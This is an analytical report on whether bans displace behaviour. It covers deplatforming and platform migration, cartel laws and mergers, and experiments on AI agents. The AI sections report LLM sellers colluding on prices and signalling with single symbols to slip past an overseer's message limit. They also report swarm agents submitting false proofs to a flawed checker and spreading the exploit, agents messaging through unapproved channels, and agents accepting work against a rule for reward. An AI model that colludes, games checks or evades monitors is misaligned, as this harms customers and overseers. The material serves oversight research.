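The activity Parler lost reappeared elsewhere. After matching, the Parler groups contained only 135 desktop and 209 mobile users, so the study could have missed a modest change in total activity. It also measured visits, not what people read or wrote, so it cannot show whether the new sites exposed them to worse content.

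*Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) finds that users' posts became less toxic after Parler returned with stricter rules, but cautions that some users may have moved to platforms such as Gab and Telegram. If the most aggressive users left, their departure accounts for part of the improvement.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from which platforms the researchers had data on. Anyone with data only from Parler would have called its closure a complete success. Chandrasekharan and colleagues had mainly Reddit's data, and the study of the two breakaway communities covered only one new website for each. That study would have missed members of r/Incels who moved to r/Braincels, another subreddit that reportedly became popular after the ban.

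The interventions also differed. Reddit closed individual forums on a site with thousands of others, so former members of r/fatpeoplehate could stay and use those. Parler's users lost the whole site, but rivals such as Gab and Rumble already offered similar material. Removing one person may differ from both. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports a fall in total attention to the influencers, which is hard to explain if their audiences had simply followed them elsewhere.

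The studies don't provide a common measure of harm, which would help to compare these cases. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they don't know whether halving the number of posts would be worthwhile if each user became 10% more toxic. Simple multiplication gives 55% of the original toxic volume, but whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each displaced post does, which is the weight w in the net-effect formula.

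### Followers who added new sites

The strongest recent study is Wei and Yang (2025), *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*. It used browsing records from 12,400 American Twitter users, who had not been removed themselves, to see how they reacted when Twitter closed Trump's account on 8 January 2021.

Their use of Twitter did not change at first but declined slightly over the following weeks. Page views on 28 alternative social networks and news sites immediately rose by about 6%, then gradually fell back. The increase on the alternative social networks was concentrated among readers of right-leaning news. People who started using the alternative sites more generally did not use Twitter less.

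Counting arrivals is an imperfect measure of displacement, because a new Gab user may have left Twitter or may now use both. Wei and Yang therefore treat leaving one site and joining another as separate processes. Their estimate of the cause is less certain, because the baseline covers only the first five days of January and Parler closed three days after Trump's removal. They found similar results using YouTube users as a comparison group, which makes the Capitol attack a less likely explanation, but Parler's users may still account for some of the new visits.

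### The meeting problem

A member who wants to carry on after a removal has to go where the others are going. Suppose there are five possible sites and two members cannot contact each other. If each chooses at random, they meet 20% of the time. Now suppose one site is well known, and each member picks it with probability 0.8 and each of the other four with probability 0.05. The chance that they meet is

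0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65

or 65%. In a community of 1,000, random choice would produce five groups of about 200, while the well-known site would attract about 800 people. AI agents that lose a shared channel have to solve the same problem.

Organisers can make one destination the obvious choice before a ban. In June 2019, Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald, hiding it from search results and warning its members to improve. The moderators responded by creating thedonald.win, where people could reserve their Reddit usernames, and advertising it in posts pinned to the top of the subreddit. The moderators had eight months to prepare before Reddit restricted the subreddit. By contrast, Reddit banned r/Incels just two weeks after quarantining it. A leading member had already talked to the moderators about moving, but he created incels.co only when the ban came, and members organised the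 move through chat channels on Discord.

Thedonald.win had 48% as many people posting as its old subreddit, compared with 13% for incels.co. The extra time probably helped thedonald.win, although it also had the advantage of being devoted to a sitting president in an election year. A warning gives a community a chance to reform, but also time to agree on where to move.

Members can also find each other by guessing the new community's name. After the 2015 ban, some regrouped in subreddits with names like r/fatpeoplehate1, but Reddit could guess the names too. It closed some of the copies before they attracted enough members, and others died out within weeks. Reddit could not close the version on Voat.

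When Reddit banned the QAnon conspiracy community r/GreatAwakening in 2018, its members could move more easily because related communities already existed on Voat. Ahmed counted 3,727 interactions in the Voat community in the 90 days before the ban, about 20 times as many as r/fatpeoplehate's counterpart had had. Monti and colleagues found that the QAnon group was more resilient and rebuilt more of its old connections, though its members may also have been more committed.

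If members can watch each other leave, they don't have to guess where the others are going. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) followed 276,431 academics from Twitter, by then renamed X, to Bluesky and found that people moved because their contacts did. People can also try several sites at once. For Parler's users, Gab was an obvious place to start. After the Capitol attack, Gab drew more attention on Twitter, Reddit and Google Search than other alternative platforms did, according to TRAILS's *Study Sheds Light on How Deplatforming After the Jan. 6 Riot*.

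The study of r/The_Donald and r/Incels recommends removing such communities early, before they have enough members to sustain a site of their own. The Parler study suggests acting against several fringe platforms at once, which would leave users with fewer obvious places to meet. The companies that host and distribute these rival sites would have to cooperate, and Parler was able to find another host and get back online within seven weeks.

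## Restricting how AI agents communicate

Researchers who study a shutdown like Parler's have to find similar people to compare with the users who lost their platform. With AI agents, researchers can run the same group twice, once with a communication channel and once without it, and read every message. These experiments show fairly clearly how language-model agents use a channel. They show less about what happens when agents lose a channel they have been using, because in most of the experiments the agents either have the channel from the start or never get it.

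### Sellers with and without a chat

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers. In the experiments described here, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 controlled all ten traders. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every seller could name an asking price for one lot and every buyer could make a bid. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and if a bid was at least as high as the ask, the pair traded at the average of the two. The researchers took $90, halfway between cost and value, as the competitive price.

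The sellers had instructions to maximise profit. In the standard version, each could send one message per round to all the others, and the instructions did not suggest using it to fix prices. The researchers ran ten sessions with this chat and ten without it.

The researchers also tested monitoring and restriction together. They warned the sellers that an oversight system was monitoring their messages and that any seller that colluded would lose its trading licence. In every round, the overseer, another language model, scored the messages for collusion from 1 to 4. If it gave a 4, all sellers received a second warning and could send no more than five characters per message for the rest of the session. In some sessions, the sellers also read a note in which their chief executive threatened to decommission any seller that did not keep healthy profit margins.

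| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | $90.52 | $88.06–92.87 | $451 |
| No chat | $87.71 | $86.18–89.69 | $613 |
| Chat with oversight | $86.24 | $85.15–87.30 | $365 |
| Chat with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $95.84–96.60 | $378 |
| Chat with both | $96.16 | $95.65–96.55 | $450 |

Trade prices were $2.81 lower without the chat, although the two intervals overlap. Asking prices differed more clearly. Sellers with a chat kept asking for more than $90, and their prices moved closer together over the session. Sellers without a chat stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds. Another language model scored the reasoning sellers wrote before acting and found significantly more attempts to coordinate when sellers could chat. Sellers without a chat still showed some inclination to cooperate,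 but it did not keep their prices up.

The chat did not raise the sellers' profits. Dividing total profit by the average margin gives roughly 40 trades per session with the chat and 80 without it, out of a possible 150. These estimates are rough because profits varied a lot between sessions, but they suggest that sellers with a chat held out for prices that buyers would not pay. Each trade creates $20 of gain for the buyer and seller to share, so the missing trades probably did more harm than the higher price.

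Oversight brought prices down to $86.24. After the overseer cut sellers' messages to five characters, some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single symbols. Agrawal and colleagues interpret "~" as a suggestion to hold prices and a downward arrow as a suggestion to lower them. This is tactical displacement within the same channel, and it was not very effective, since asking prices became more spread out.

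The experiment can't show how much of the fall in prices came from the limit on messages, because the same sellers also faced an overseer and a threat to their licences. The sessions without a chat come closest to testing a restriction alone. Prices in those sessions were also below $90, but the sellers never had a chat, so the sessions don't test the effect of taking one away.

Under pressure from the chief executive, sellers traded at more than $96, and adding oversight lowered the price by only ten cents. Collusion may not fully explain these prices. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a seller facing decommissioning for low margins has a reason to hold out for a high price whatever the others do. If they are right, restricting messages would not have lowered those prices.

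### A private channel inside a team

The sellers in the auction were rivals who could gain from a deal, whereas the agents in *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) work for the same team. In one task, each agent represents a software engineer. The agents discuss who should do which job, and then each claims one. The team scores more for completing many high-priority jobs, and less if work goes to engineers with the wrong skills or if two agents claim the same job.

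Normally, all the agents talk on one public channel. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well, without suggesting that they use it against the others. They tested each of 19 models on ten versions of the task, with and without the private channel.

The researchers measured talk and action separately. For talk, GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion was central to the discussion). For action, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. They then subtracted the pair's average regret from the other agents' average. If the pair missed out on 2 points each and the others on 5 each, the pair had an advantage of 3.

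With the private channel, the average score for talk rose by 0.51, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 points, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, close to the half expected by chance. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then often don't act on the plan.

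Even the increase in talk may be partly innocent. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and proposes that they avoid duplicates. The team would want this, except that the other members couldn't read the message. The scores were also imprecise. They matched the judgments of three human raters fairly well on the simplest scoring question and less well on the other two, although individual raters did not agree with each other much better.

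The researchers increased the number of task versions from 10 to 50 for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found that the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for its large effect in the first test.

Instructions made much more difference than the channel. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. The score for talk also rose by at least one point in 15 models, compared with two when the pair was not told this.

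The team's overall performance was a poor guide to whether agents were colluding. In a hospital task where agents managed patients and supplies, the researchers measured the team's loss on a scale where 0 was the best possible result. When coalitions that included the agent controlling shared supplies acted in their own interest, they usually did better than the other agents, but the team's loss stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as with honest agents. The loss rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 only when the coalition was instructed to damage the team even though this also hurt the coalition.

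Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk. Opening a channel also doesn't show what would happen if an operator closed it, since existing collusion may persist.

### Matching without messages

Closing a channel can only stop coordination that depends on it. People who can't communicate often make the same choice by picking whatever stands out, as when members of a banned forum all move to the best-known alternative site. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

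In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the "pick" version, the player chooses any option. In the "coordinate" version, the player and an unseen partner earn points only if they choose the same option.

The score is the chance that two randomly selected players match, multiplied by the number of options. If n players choose among m options, and nⱼ of them choose option j, then

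score = m × Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose ten players have five options, and six choose one while four choose another. The chance that two randomly picked players match is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 47%. Multiplying that by the number of options gives a score of 2.33. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and perfect agreement gives 5.

The table compares people with large models from two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

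| Test | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched little more often than chance unless they had a reason to, while the models matched almost as often without a partner as with one. For example, one question offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. When people were trying to coordinate, most chose money, and two of them would match 87% of the time, compared with 54% for two models. When the task was only to pick, the figure fell to 29% for people but was 56% for the models.

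Aharon and colleagues also found that models from one family matched substantially more often than a mixed group, because their answers varied less. Their comparison with people in Nottingham is inconsistent, because the scores above put Llama ahead but they write that people did better. Either way, many of these matches came from the models' similarity, which a ban on messages would not remove.

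However, some of the matching came from how the researchers presented the options. Models often chose whichever option came first. Even GPT-oss-120B, which reasons at length before answering, often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Each question appeared in only three different orders. On a five-option question, a model that always chose the first option would score about 1.6 if each order began with a different one. An operator could prevent these matches by showing every agent a different order. That would not help with prices, which don't come in a list, and agents might still settle on the same round number.

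Nobody loses when two players choose the same prize, so these questions test matching rather than collusion. Another game in the study is closer to dividing up a market. Two players sit at different places on a board scattered with disks of different values. Without communicating, each decides which player should get each disk. If they agree, that player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. When paired with recorded choices by human players, GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a strategy that gives every disk to the nearest player. The two sides together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 when both were human. Two delivery companies could use the same rule to divide a city without communicating, and their customers would then pay higher prices.

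Agents that lose a channel may also try to find each other somewhere else, as members of a banned forum do. With five possible meeting places, a matching score of 2.5 would mean that half of all pairs chose the same place. Nobody in these experiments had to choose a meeting place, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

### One hundred agents and a flawed checker

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents had three shared channels: a public bulletin board, direct messages, and a library to which the system automatically added every proof the checker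 accepted.

tbreak reports that all the agents used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the same core instructions. But each had a randomly assigned mathematical persona. Under the instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to get around the checker would earn no credit.

The agents solved 37 of the conjectures in just under an hour. Then one found a flaw that let it submit false proofs that the checker accepted. The system added these proofs to the library, where agents looking for useful techniques learned how to cheat. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the method also spread through direct messages. Within 27 minutes, the agents had submitted false proofs for all 34 remaining conjectures.

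Not all of the agents took part:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw and disregarded the rule against cheating |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused and tried to expose the cheating |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

The converts had seen other agents cheat without consequences. One wrote that the threat of losing credit "now appears to be a bluff". They also had a reason to hurry, because under the rules the first agent to get a proof accepted locked that conjecture for everyone else.

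The whistleblowers checked the suspicious proofs, warned other agents, staged boycotts and filed complaints. But they could not remove a false proof from the library or penalise the agents that had submitted it, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over.

### The argument for open channels

Paglieri and colleagues conclude that operators should not respond to such cheating by cutting agents off from each other. They claim, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express, that depriving agents of legitimate channels only encourages them to set up unmonitored ones. They want operators to provide "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels" instead, along with graduated penalties and a way for agents to help make the rules. According to The Next Web's summary, the agents could see the fraud only because the channels were open, so closing them would have removed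 the scrutiny without preventing the cheating.

Press accounts of the study mention no run in which the researchers removed the channels, so on this evidence the claim about restriction is an inference. They report that the same split between cheaters and whistleblowers appeared in independent runs, but repeating the experiment with the channels open can't show what agents do when the channels are closed.

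The part about scrutiny has more support but is overstated. One agent found the flaw on its own, so closing the channels would not have prevented the first false proof. But many of the other cheaters learned the method from the library. Without the library, they might have kept working honestly, or the first agent might have claimed the remaining conjectures by itself. Nobody can tell from this run how many of the 34 false proofs would still have gone through.

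The scrutiny did not reduce the harm either. With every channel open, 62 agents noticed nothing, and the objections of 24 others did not save any conjectures. For the objections to help, the researchers would have needed to read them and act on them during the run. They could also have restricted some channels and not others, for instance by holding new proofs back from the library until they passed a stronger check, while leaving the bulletin board open for warnings. This would have slowed the cheating without stopping agents from objecting, although some agents would still have learned of the flaw through direct messages.

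The claim that restriction drives agents to hidden channels is based partly on real events. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes incidents disclosed in 2026 in which agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages in places their developers had not approved. The incidents show that agents can do this, but not that restriction caused it, because there was no comparison with similar agents that had an approved channel. Agents that wanted help with cheating might have avoided a monitored channel even if one had been available.

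COLOSSEUM provides some evidence that open communication can help agents detect each other's lies. In a meeting-scheduling task, Nakamura and colleagues planted agents that falsely announced that a colleague was away all week. When each planted agent lied about a different colleague, the other agents in well-connected networks often rejected the lies because they could check with agents nearby. Cutting links between agents would have made this harder. But when all the planted agents told the same lie about one colleague, belief in it grew with the number of liars in most networks, including well-connected ones. Giving every agent a reliable record of that colleague's availability worked better, reducing the number that believed the lie from 8 in 40 to none.

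The same researchers tested an audited channel. They told two agents in the software task to collude and let them keep their private channel, but had a language model read it and report any secret deals on the public board. Over 40 versions of the task, the pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 points to 0.42. The estimated reduction is imprecise (interval 0.71 to 6.06 points), but it is the best evidence here that an operator can reduce collusion without closing the channel.

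An audit can also push collusion into other channels, because the risk of being caught makes a channel less attractive, just as a limit on messages does. Honest agents have little reason to leave an audited channel, so auditors could still see useful conversation there while the colluders go elsewhere. The pair in the software task had only one private channel, so the experiment could not show whether they would have moved to another.

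## Outlawing cartels and the mergers that followed

The simulated metals market always had five AI sellers, whether they sent messages or stayed silent, but real firms can merge. If the law forbids two companies to agree on a price, one can buy the other, and the merged company can set a single price for everything it sells. A ban on cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to fix prices or divide up customers, may therefore end an agreement while the firms keep coordinating as one company.

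The law has long treated cartels and mergers differently. As Lamoreaux (2019) explains in *The Problem of Bigness*, the US Supreme Court held in 1911 that price-fixing agreements were illegal in themselves, but that a merged company broke the law only if its purpose was to restrain trade. The court inferred that purpose from how the company had treated its competitors.

### Why firms form cartels when they could merge

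Firms sometimes form cartels instead of merging, even though cartel members often cheat on each other and a merged company doesn't have that problem. One reason may be that mergers have drawbacks too, as Bittlingmayer (1984) points out in *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* He cites Charles Flint, who promoted many American mergers around 1900 and thought that managers worked less hard once their own factory was a small part of a large combination.

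A ban on cartels can lead firms to merge, as in this example based on Bittlingmayer's argument but with invented numbers. Suppose an industry could earn an extra $10 million a year by charging a monopoly price. Its cartel collapses half the time, so the firms earn an extra $5 million a year on average. A merger would secure the full $10 million but add $6 million in management costs, leaving $4 million, so the firms prefer the cartel. If a ban then makes the cartel too risky, they merge, because merging still earns them an extra $4 million while competing earns them nothing extra.

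Customers now overpay by $10 million a year, up from an average of $5 million before the ban. The merger is channel 2 in the two-channel model. In this example, the ban leads to competition only if merging costs the firms more than $10 million a year or the authority blocks it.

### Britain's 1956 Act

Britain's Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1956 made firms register agreements that limited competition, and a new court decided which agreements could continue. Many manufacturing industries had price agreements at the time and many others had none, so the economist George Symeonidis could compare the two groups. Anything that affected British industry as a whole, such as a recession, should have affected both.

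*Are Cartel Laws Bad for Business?* (Symeonidis, 2000) follows the two groups of industries from 1954 to 1973. Price competition intensified in the formerly cartelized industries and did not change in the others. The law had no significant effect on profits but a strong effect on industry structure. *Price Competition and Market Structure* (Symeonidis, 2000), which covers 1958 to 1977, finds that tougher price competition raised concentration, the share of an industry's sales held by its largest firms. Concentration rose both in industries that spend heavily on advertising or research and in those that don't.

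Symeonidis explains how competition could become tougher without reducing profits, using models in which firms are free to enter and leave an industry. Suppose ten firms each spend £1 million a year on fixed costs such as factories and offices. Under a cartel, their sales bring in £10 million more than they spend on materials and labour, which just covers those fixed costs. If they had been earning more, other firms would have entered. After the ban, competition cuts the £10 million to £6 million. Four firms close or sell out to rivals, and the remaining six break even. Profits are zero before and after the ban, but customers pay £4 million less because they no longer support four unnecessary sets of factories and offices. The economist Reinhard Selten predicted in 1984 that cartel laws would reduce the number of firms but not their long-run profits, as Symeonidis notes in a later article.

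A rise in concentration after a ban isn't proof of displacement, because it can happen when the surviving firms compete, as in this example, or when firms merge to avoid competing, as in the earlier one. An authority would have to examine prices to tell the two cases apart. In Britain, the evidence that price competition intensified suggests that firms did not simply rebuild their cartels through mergers. The profit figures are less informative, since either savings on fixed costs or a recovery in prices once there were fewer sellers could have kept profits up.

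### The American merger wave

The most famous possible case of firms moving from cartels to mergers is much older. The Sherman Act of 1890 was the first federal law against cartels and monopolies in the United States, but at first nobody knew how the courts would apply it. In 1895, in the *E. C. Knight* case, the Supreme Court allowed the Sugar Trust to keep the competitors it had bought, and many lawyers concluded that mergers were legal. The courts then began to rule against price agreements. Bittlingmayer compares these rulings with the number of manufacturing and mining firms that disappeared into mergers.

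| Year | Rulings against price agreements | Firms that disappeared into mergers |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 | *Trans-Missouri* (railways) | 69 |
| 1898 | *Joint Traffic* (railways); *Addyston* in the appeals court (iron pipes) | 303 |
| 1899 | *Addyston* in the Supreme Court | 1,208 |

Bittlingmayer estimates that between a quarter and a half of American industry took part in the merger wave. The Supreme Court did not rule against a merger of competitors under the Sherman Act until 1904. Bittlingmayer also shows that mergers tended to increase in the same quarter as an important ruling or within the next two quarters.

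Some firms clearly merged because of the law. The six pipe makers that lost the *Addyston* case merged in 1898. In 1903, lawyers told the executive committee of du Pont, the explosives manufacturer, that its combination of cartel agreements and separate subsidiaries was "absolutely illegal". One lawyer advised the company to avoid such contracts and rely on its own legal status as a corporation. Du Pont consolidated its properties that year.

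Sceptics doubt that the law could have caused such a large merger wave. From 1895 to 1899, the federal government brought only seven cases against agreements between competitors, though there were probably hundreds of cartels. Bittlingmayer replies that firms also worried about legal costs, bad publicity and new state laws. He adds that the threat of prosecution could weaken a cartel that nobody had prosecuted. Members have less reason to keep to an agreement they expect to end soon.

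Britain had a smaller merger wave at about the same time, even though it did not penalise price agreements. Its busiest year had 73 mergers, ten times as many as its quietest, whereas the American peak of 191 was about twenty times the lowest figure. Bittlingmayer found that the two countries' merger figures tended to rise and fall together, but he could not identify a plausible common cause.

### The rival explanation

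In *The Great Merger Movement*, Lamoreaux argues that price wars caused the American mergers. Manufacturers had invested in expensive machinery for mass production, and many of their industries grew very fast after 1887. A deep depression followed in 1893. Firms cut prices so severely and for so long that the usual forms of collusion could not stop the price wars. When the economy recovered later in the decade, manufacturers took advantage of rising stock prices to arrange industry-wide mergers.

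High fixed costs make a price war hard to end. Bittlingmayer illustrates this with two taxis and three people going to the airport. Each taxi holds two passengers, and the trip costs the driver $6 whether he takes one or two. Each passenger will pay up to $7. If the drivers compete, they undercut each other until the fare reaches $3, when even a full taxi only breaks even. One driver then gives up, and the other can charge $7 again, which brings the first one back, so there is no stable competitive fare. If the drivers agreed to charge $7, they could take all three passengers and share a profit of $9. A steel maker in a depression is in a similar position because it must pay for its furnaces whether or not it uses them.

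Bittlingmayer thinks that the wish to escape this problem explains the cartels and mergers at least as well as the pursuit of monopoly profits does. He and Lamoreaux therefore agree that fixed costs mattered, but they disagree about why firms stopped relying on cartels. Bittlingmayer argues that the courts made cartels too risky, so coordination moved into merged companies. In Lamoreaux's account, cartels had already failed to control prices, and many of the mergers would presumably have happened without the law. Only Bittlingmayer's account would make the mergers a case of displacement as this report defines it.

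The rulings and the economic recovery came in the same few years, so the timing doesn't show whether the rulings caused the mergers. Flint told a federal commission that Germany had fewer mergers because its courts upheld price agreements. But that was one promoter's opinion, and mergers also increased sharply in Britain without a ban on such agreements. Most plausibly, price wars gave American firms a reason to combine, and the courts then ruled out price agreements, which were cheaper than merging. The cases of the pipe makers and du Pont show that this happened in particular industries, but not how many other firms would have merged anyway.

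About 1,800 firms merged into nearly 160 combinations, and by Lamoreaux's conservative estimate, about a third of these started with more than 70% of their market. Most of the dominant combinations did not stay dominant for long, because their high prices attracted new competitors. Lamoreaux finds in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* that most of the combinations were less efficient than these rivals. US Steel was an exception, and controlled enough iron ore to lead its industry for decades. So even if the law did push cartels into mergers, new competitors later undid much of the harm.

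### Leniency laws and modern mergers

Since the 1990s, many countries have tried to break up cartels with leniency laws, which reduce or cancel the penalty for a member that confesses and helps to convict the others. *Busted! Now What?* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2014) describes a British case in which the toy manufacturer Hasbro had helped two retailers, Argos and Littlewoods, to fix the prices of some of its toys. Hasbro came forward in 2002 and avoided a potential fine of $9.8 million, while Argos had to pay $27.5 million and Littlewoods $8.5 million. Under the European Commission's rules, only one firm can escape the fine completely, so each has a reason to confess first.

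These laws provide a better test than the American merger wave, because countries adopted them at different times. In *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019) studied 54,189 firms in 63 countries from 1990 to 2012. They compared how firms changed when their country adopted a law with how firms changed in countries that had not yet adopted one.

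Firms' gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, fell 14.8% from their average before the laws. A firm that had kept $30 of every $100 in sales would then keep about $25.60. The annual value of mergers rose from 0.6% of firms' total assets to 1.3%.

Both results held when the researchers matched each firm with one of similar size in the same industry, in a country with a similar income per person. They also held for leniency laws in the countries to which a firm's industry exported. This is a useful check because a foreign country is unlikely to time its law to fit conditions in the firm's home market. The size of the effect is less certain. The 2014 paper, an early draft of the same research, estimated a 23% fall in margins.

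In the draft, the researchers also found that after a law took effect, a firm was more likely to be acquired by another in the same industry and country. They found no such increase in acquisitions across industries or borders, which would have done less to replace a national cartel.

This research covers firms in general, most of which may never have belonged to a cartel. *The Dynamics of Mergers among (Ex)Co-Conspirators in the Shadow of Cartel Enforcement* (Marx and Zhou, 2018) instead follows firms that the European Commission had found guilty of taking part in cartels. These firms merged with each other substantially faster after their cartel ended, and leniency appeared to make the mergers happen sooner. But the mergers occurred mainly in a few industries and usually involved only a minority of a cartel's members. If most members remain separate, a merger between two of them may not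 restore the cartel's price.

### Did the mergers undo the gain?

On average, mergers had not restored firms' margins by 2012. The 14.8% fall in margins already includes any increase due to mergers, so the typical firm still earned less on its sales than before. But mergers seem to have offset part of the fall. Dong and colleagues found that profitability fell less at firms that merged than at similar firms that did not. It also fell less than at similar firms that tried to merge and failed, so the difference isn't just due to which firms wanted to merge.

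The merged firms' higher profits could have come from higher prices or lower production costs. To find out which, the researchers looked at the share prices of companies in industries that bought from the merging firms. A merger that only reduced costs should not hurt these customers and might even lower the prices they paid. But when firms announced mergers after a leniency law, their likely customers' shares fell compared with those of other companies. Investors evidently expected the merged firms to charge more.

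Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. In the early draft, which gave more weight to efficiency, the laws reduced prices and firms then merged to spread their fixed costs over more output, much as in the British example with ten firms. Some mergers probably reduced costs, but the later evidence from customers' share prices suggests that many also raised prices. Dong and colleagues conclude that enforcement against cartels may work fully only alongside strong merger review, which would make it harder for firms to replace a cartel with a merger.

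### Airlines and their future fares

Firms that cannot make agreements or merge may still coordinate tacitly by watching what their rivals publish. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2016), in *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*, found that when price-fixing became more costly, US companies revealed more about their customers, contracts and products in their financial reports. These details may help investors, but competitors can use them too. The same companies became vaguer about the competition they faced, which might have been useful information for regulators.

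American airlines had a faster way to exchange information. They sent their fares to a shared database run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, and could include fares that took effect later. For example, an airline charging $200 on a route could announce a fare of $240 starting in two weeks. If its rivals announced the same increase, they would all raise their fares. If they didn't, the airline could withdraw the new fare before losing any passengers.

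In December 1992, the US Department of Justice sued eight major airlines and the company that ran the fare database. The airlines settled and accepted limits on using it to communicate. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was likely to affect more with parts it was likely to affect less. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement, and the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. She concludes that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

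Fares fell while the government was investigating and rose once its restrictions were in place. This suggests the airlines were responding more to the scrutiny than to the loss of the channel. Comparing fares only before and during the investigation would have made the intervention look successful.

Miller also examined airlines that competed on many of the same routes. If one cuts its fare on a route, the other can retaliate on all the rest, so both have more reason to keep fares high. Sharing many routes mattered less to fares for a time and then became important again, as one would expect if the airlines had resumed coordinating.

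Airlines did not need the old announcements to coordinate fares. An airline can raise a fare immediately, wait to see whether its rivals follow, and reverse the increase if they don't. It loses some sales in the meantime, but perhaps not many if rivals respond quickly. The government could limit announcements of future fares, but it could hardly stop airlines from publishing current ones, because passengers need to see a fare before buying a ticket. Bidders in an auction can signal through their bids for much the same reason.

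## Replacing colluding AI agents and mixing models

After the American airlines settled with the government, the same companies kept setting fares on the same routes, and they still knew how their rivals tended to respond. A company that runs AI agents can intervene more deeply by replacing an agent, erasing its memory or swapping in another developer's model.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Joshua Cahyono tried these measures on pairs of language-model agents that had already begun to collude. The experiments with communication channels mostly did not address that case.

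### A rule that the agents could not follow

Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced the task earlier in 2026. As Cahyono describes it, two agents called Alice and Bob each check whether a piece of Python code does what its specification requires. Each agent then sends two messages of up to 200 characters to the other and decides whether to accept or reject the other's work. This ends the episode, and the next one uses new code.

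Under the rule, an agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, a record of everything the partner did with its tools. The logs are between 2,000 and 24,000 characters, so they never fit into the messages, and an agent that obeys the rule has to reject every time.

The reward encourages agents to accept each other's work. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is right, and another 10 if the partner's verdict on its own work is right. When both have done their work correctly, each earns 20 points if both accept and nothing if both reject. The agents are instructed to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, but Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work, while in others one agent privately decided that a summary was good enough.

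An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept, and collusion has formed once this has happened twice. At that point, Cahyono saved the pair's entire history. The pair could then resume from the same moment under each intervention, so each pair served as its own comparison.

The study used 45 histories, 15 from each of three models (GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), and 1,325 runs. Most runs continued for up to five episodes after the intervention. Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of 450 episodes, so any collusion that continued after an intervention must have come from the agents' earlier experience.

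### Ending the reward and adding a penalty

The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |

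DeepSeek and Gemini pairs kept colluding at almost the same rate after a notice that the reward had ended. GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded less after the notice, but in only 8 of the 15 histories, so the fall could be due to chance.

In the penalty versions, the reward stayed in place, but an agent lost 10 points each time it accepted work without the full log. This was a weak test of deterrence. An agent that accepts correct work earns 10 points for being right and loses 10 to the penalty, so accepting leaves it no worse off than rejecting. Its acceptance also earns its partner 10 points. Two agents that accept each other's correct work therefore each gain 10 points, compared with none if both reject. A larger penalty might have ended the collusion.

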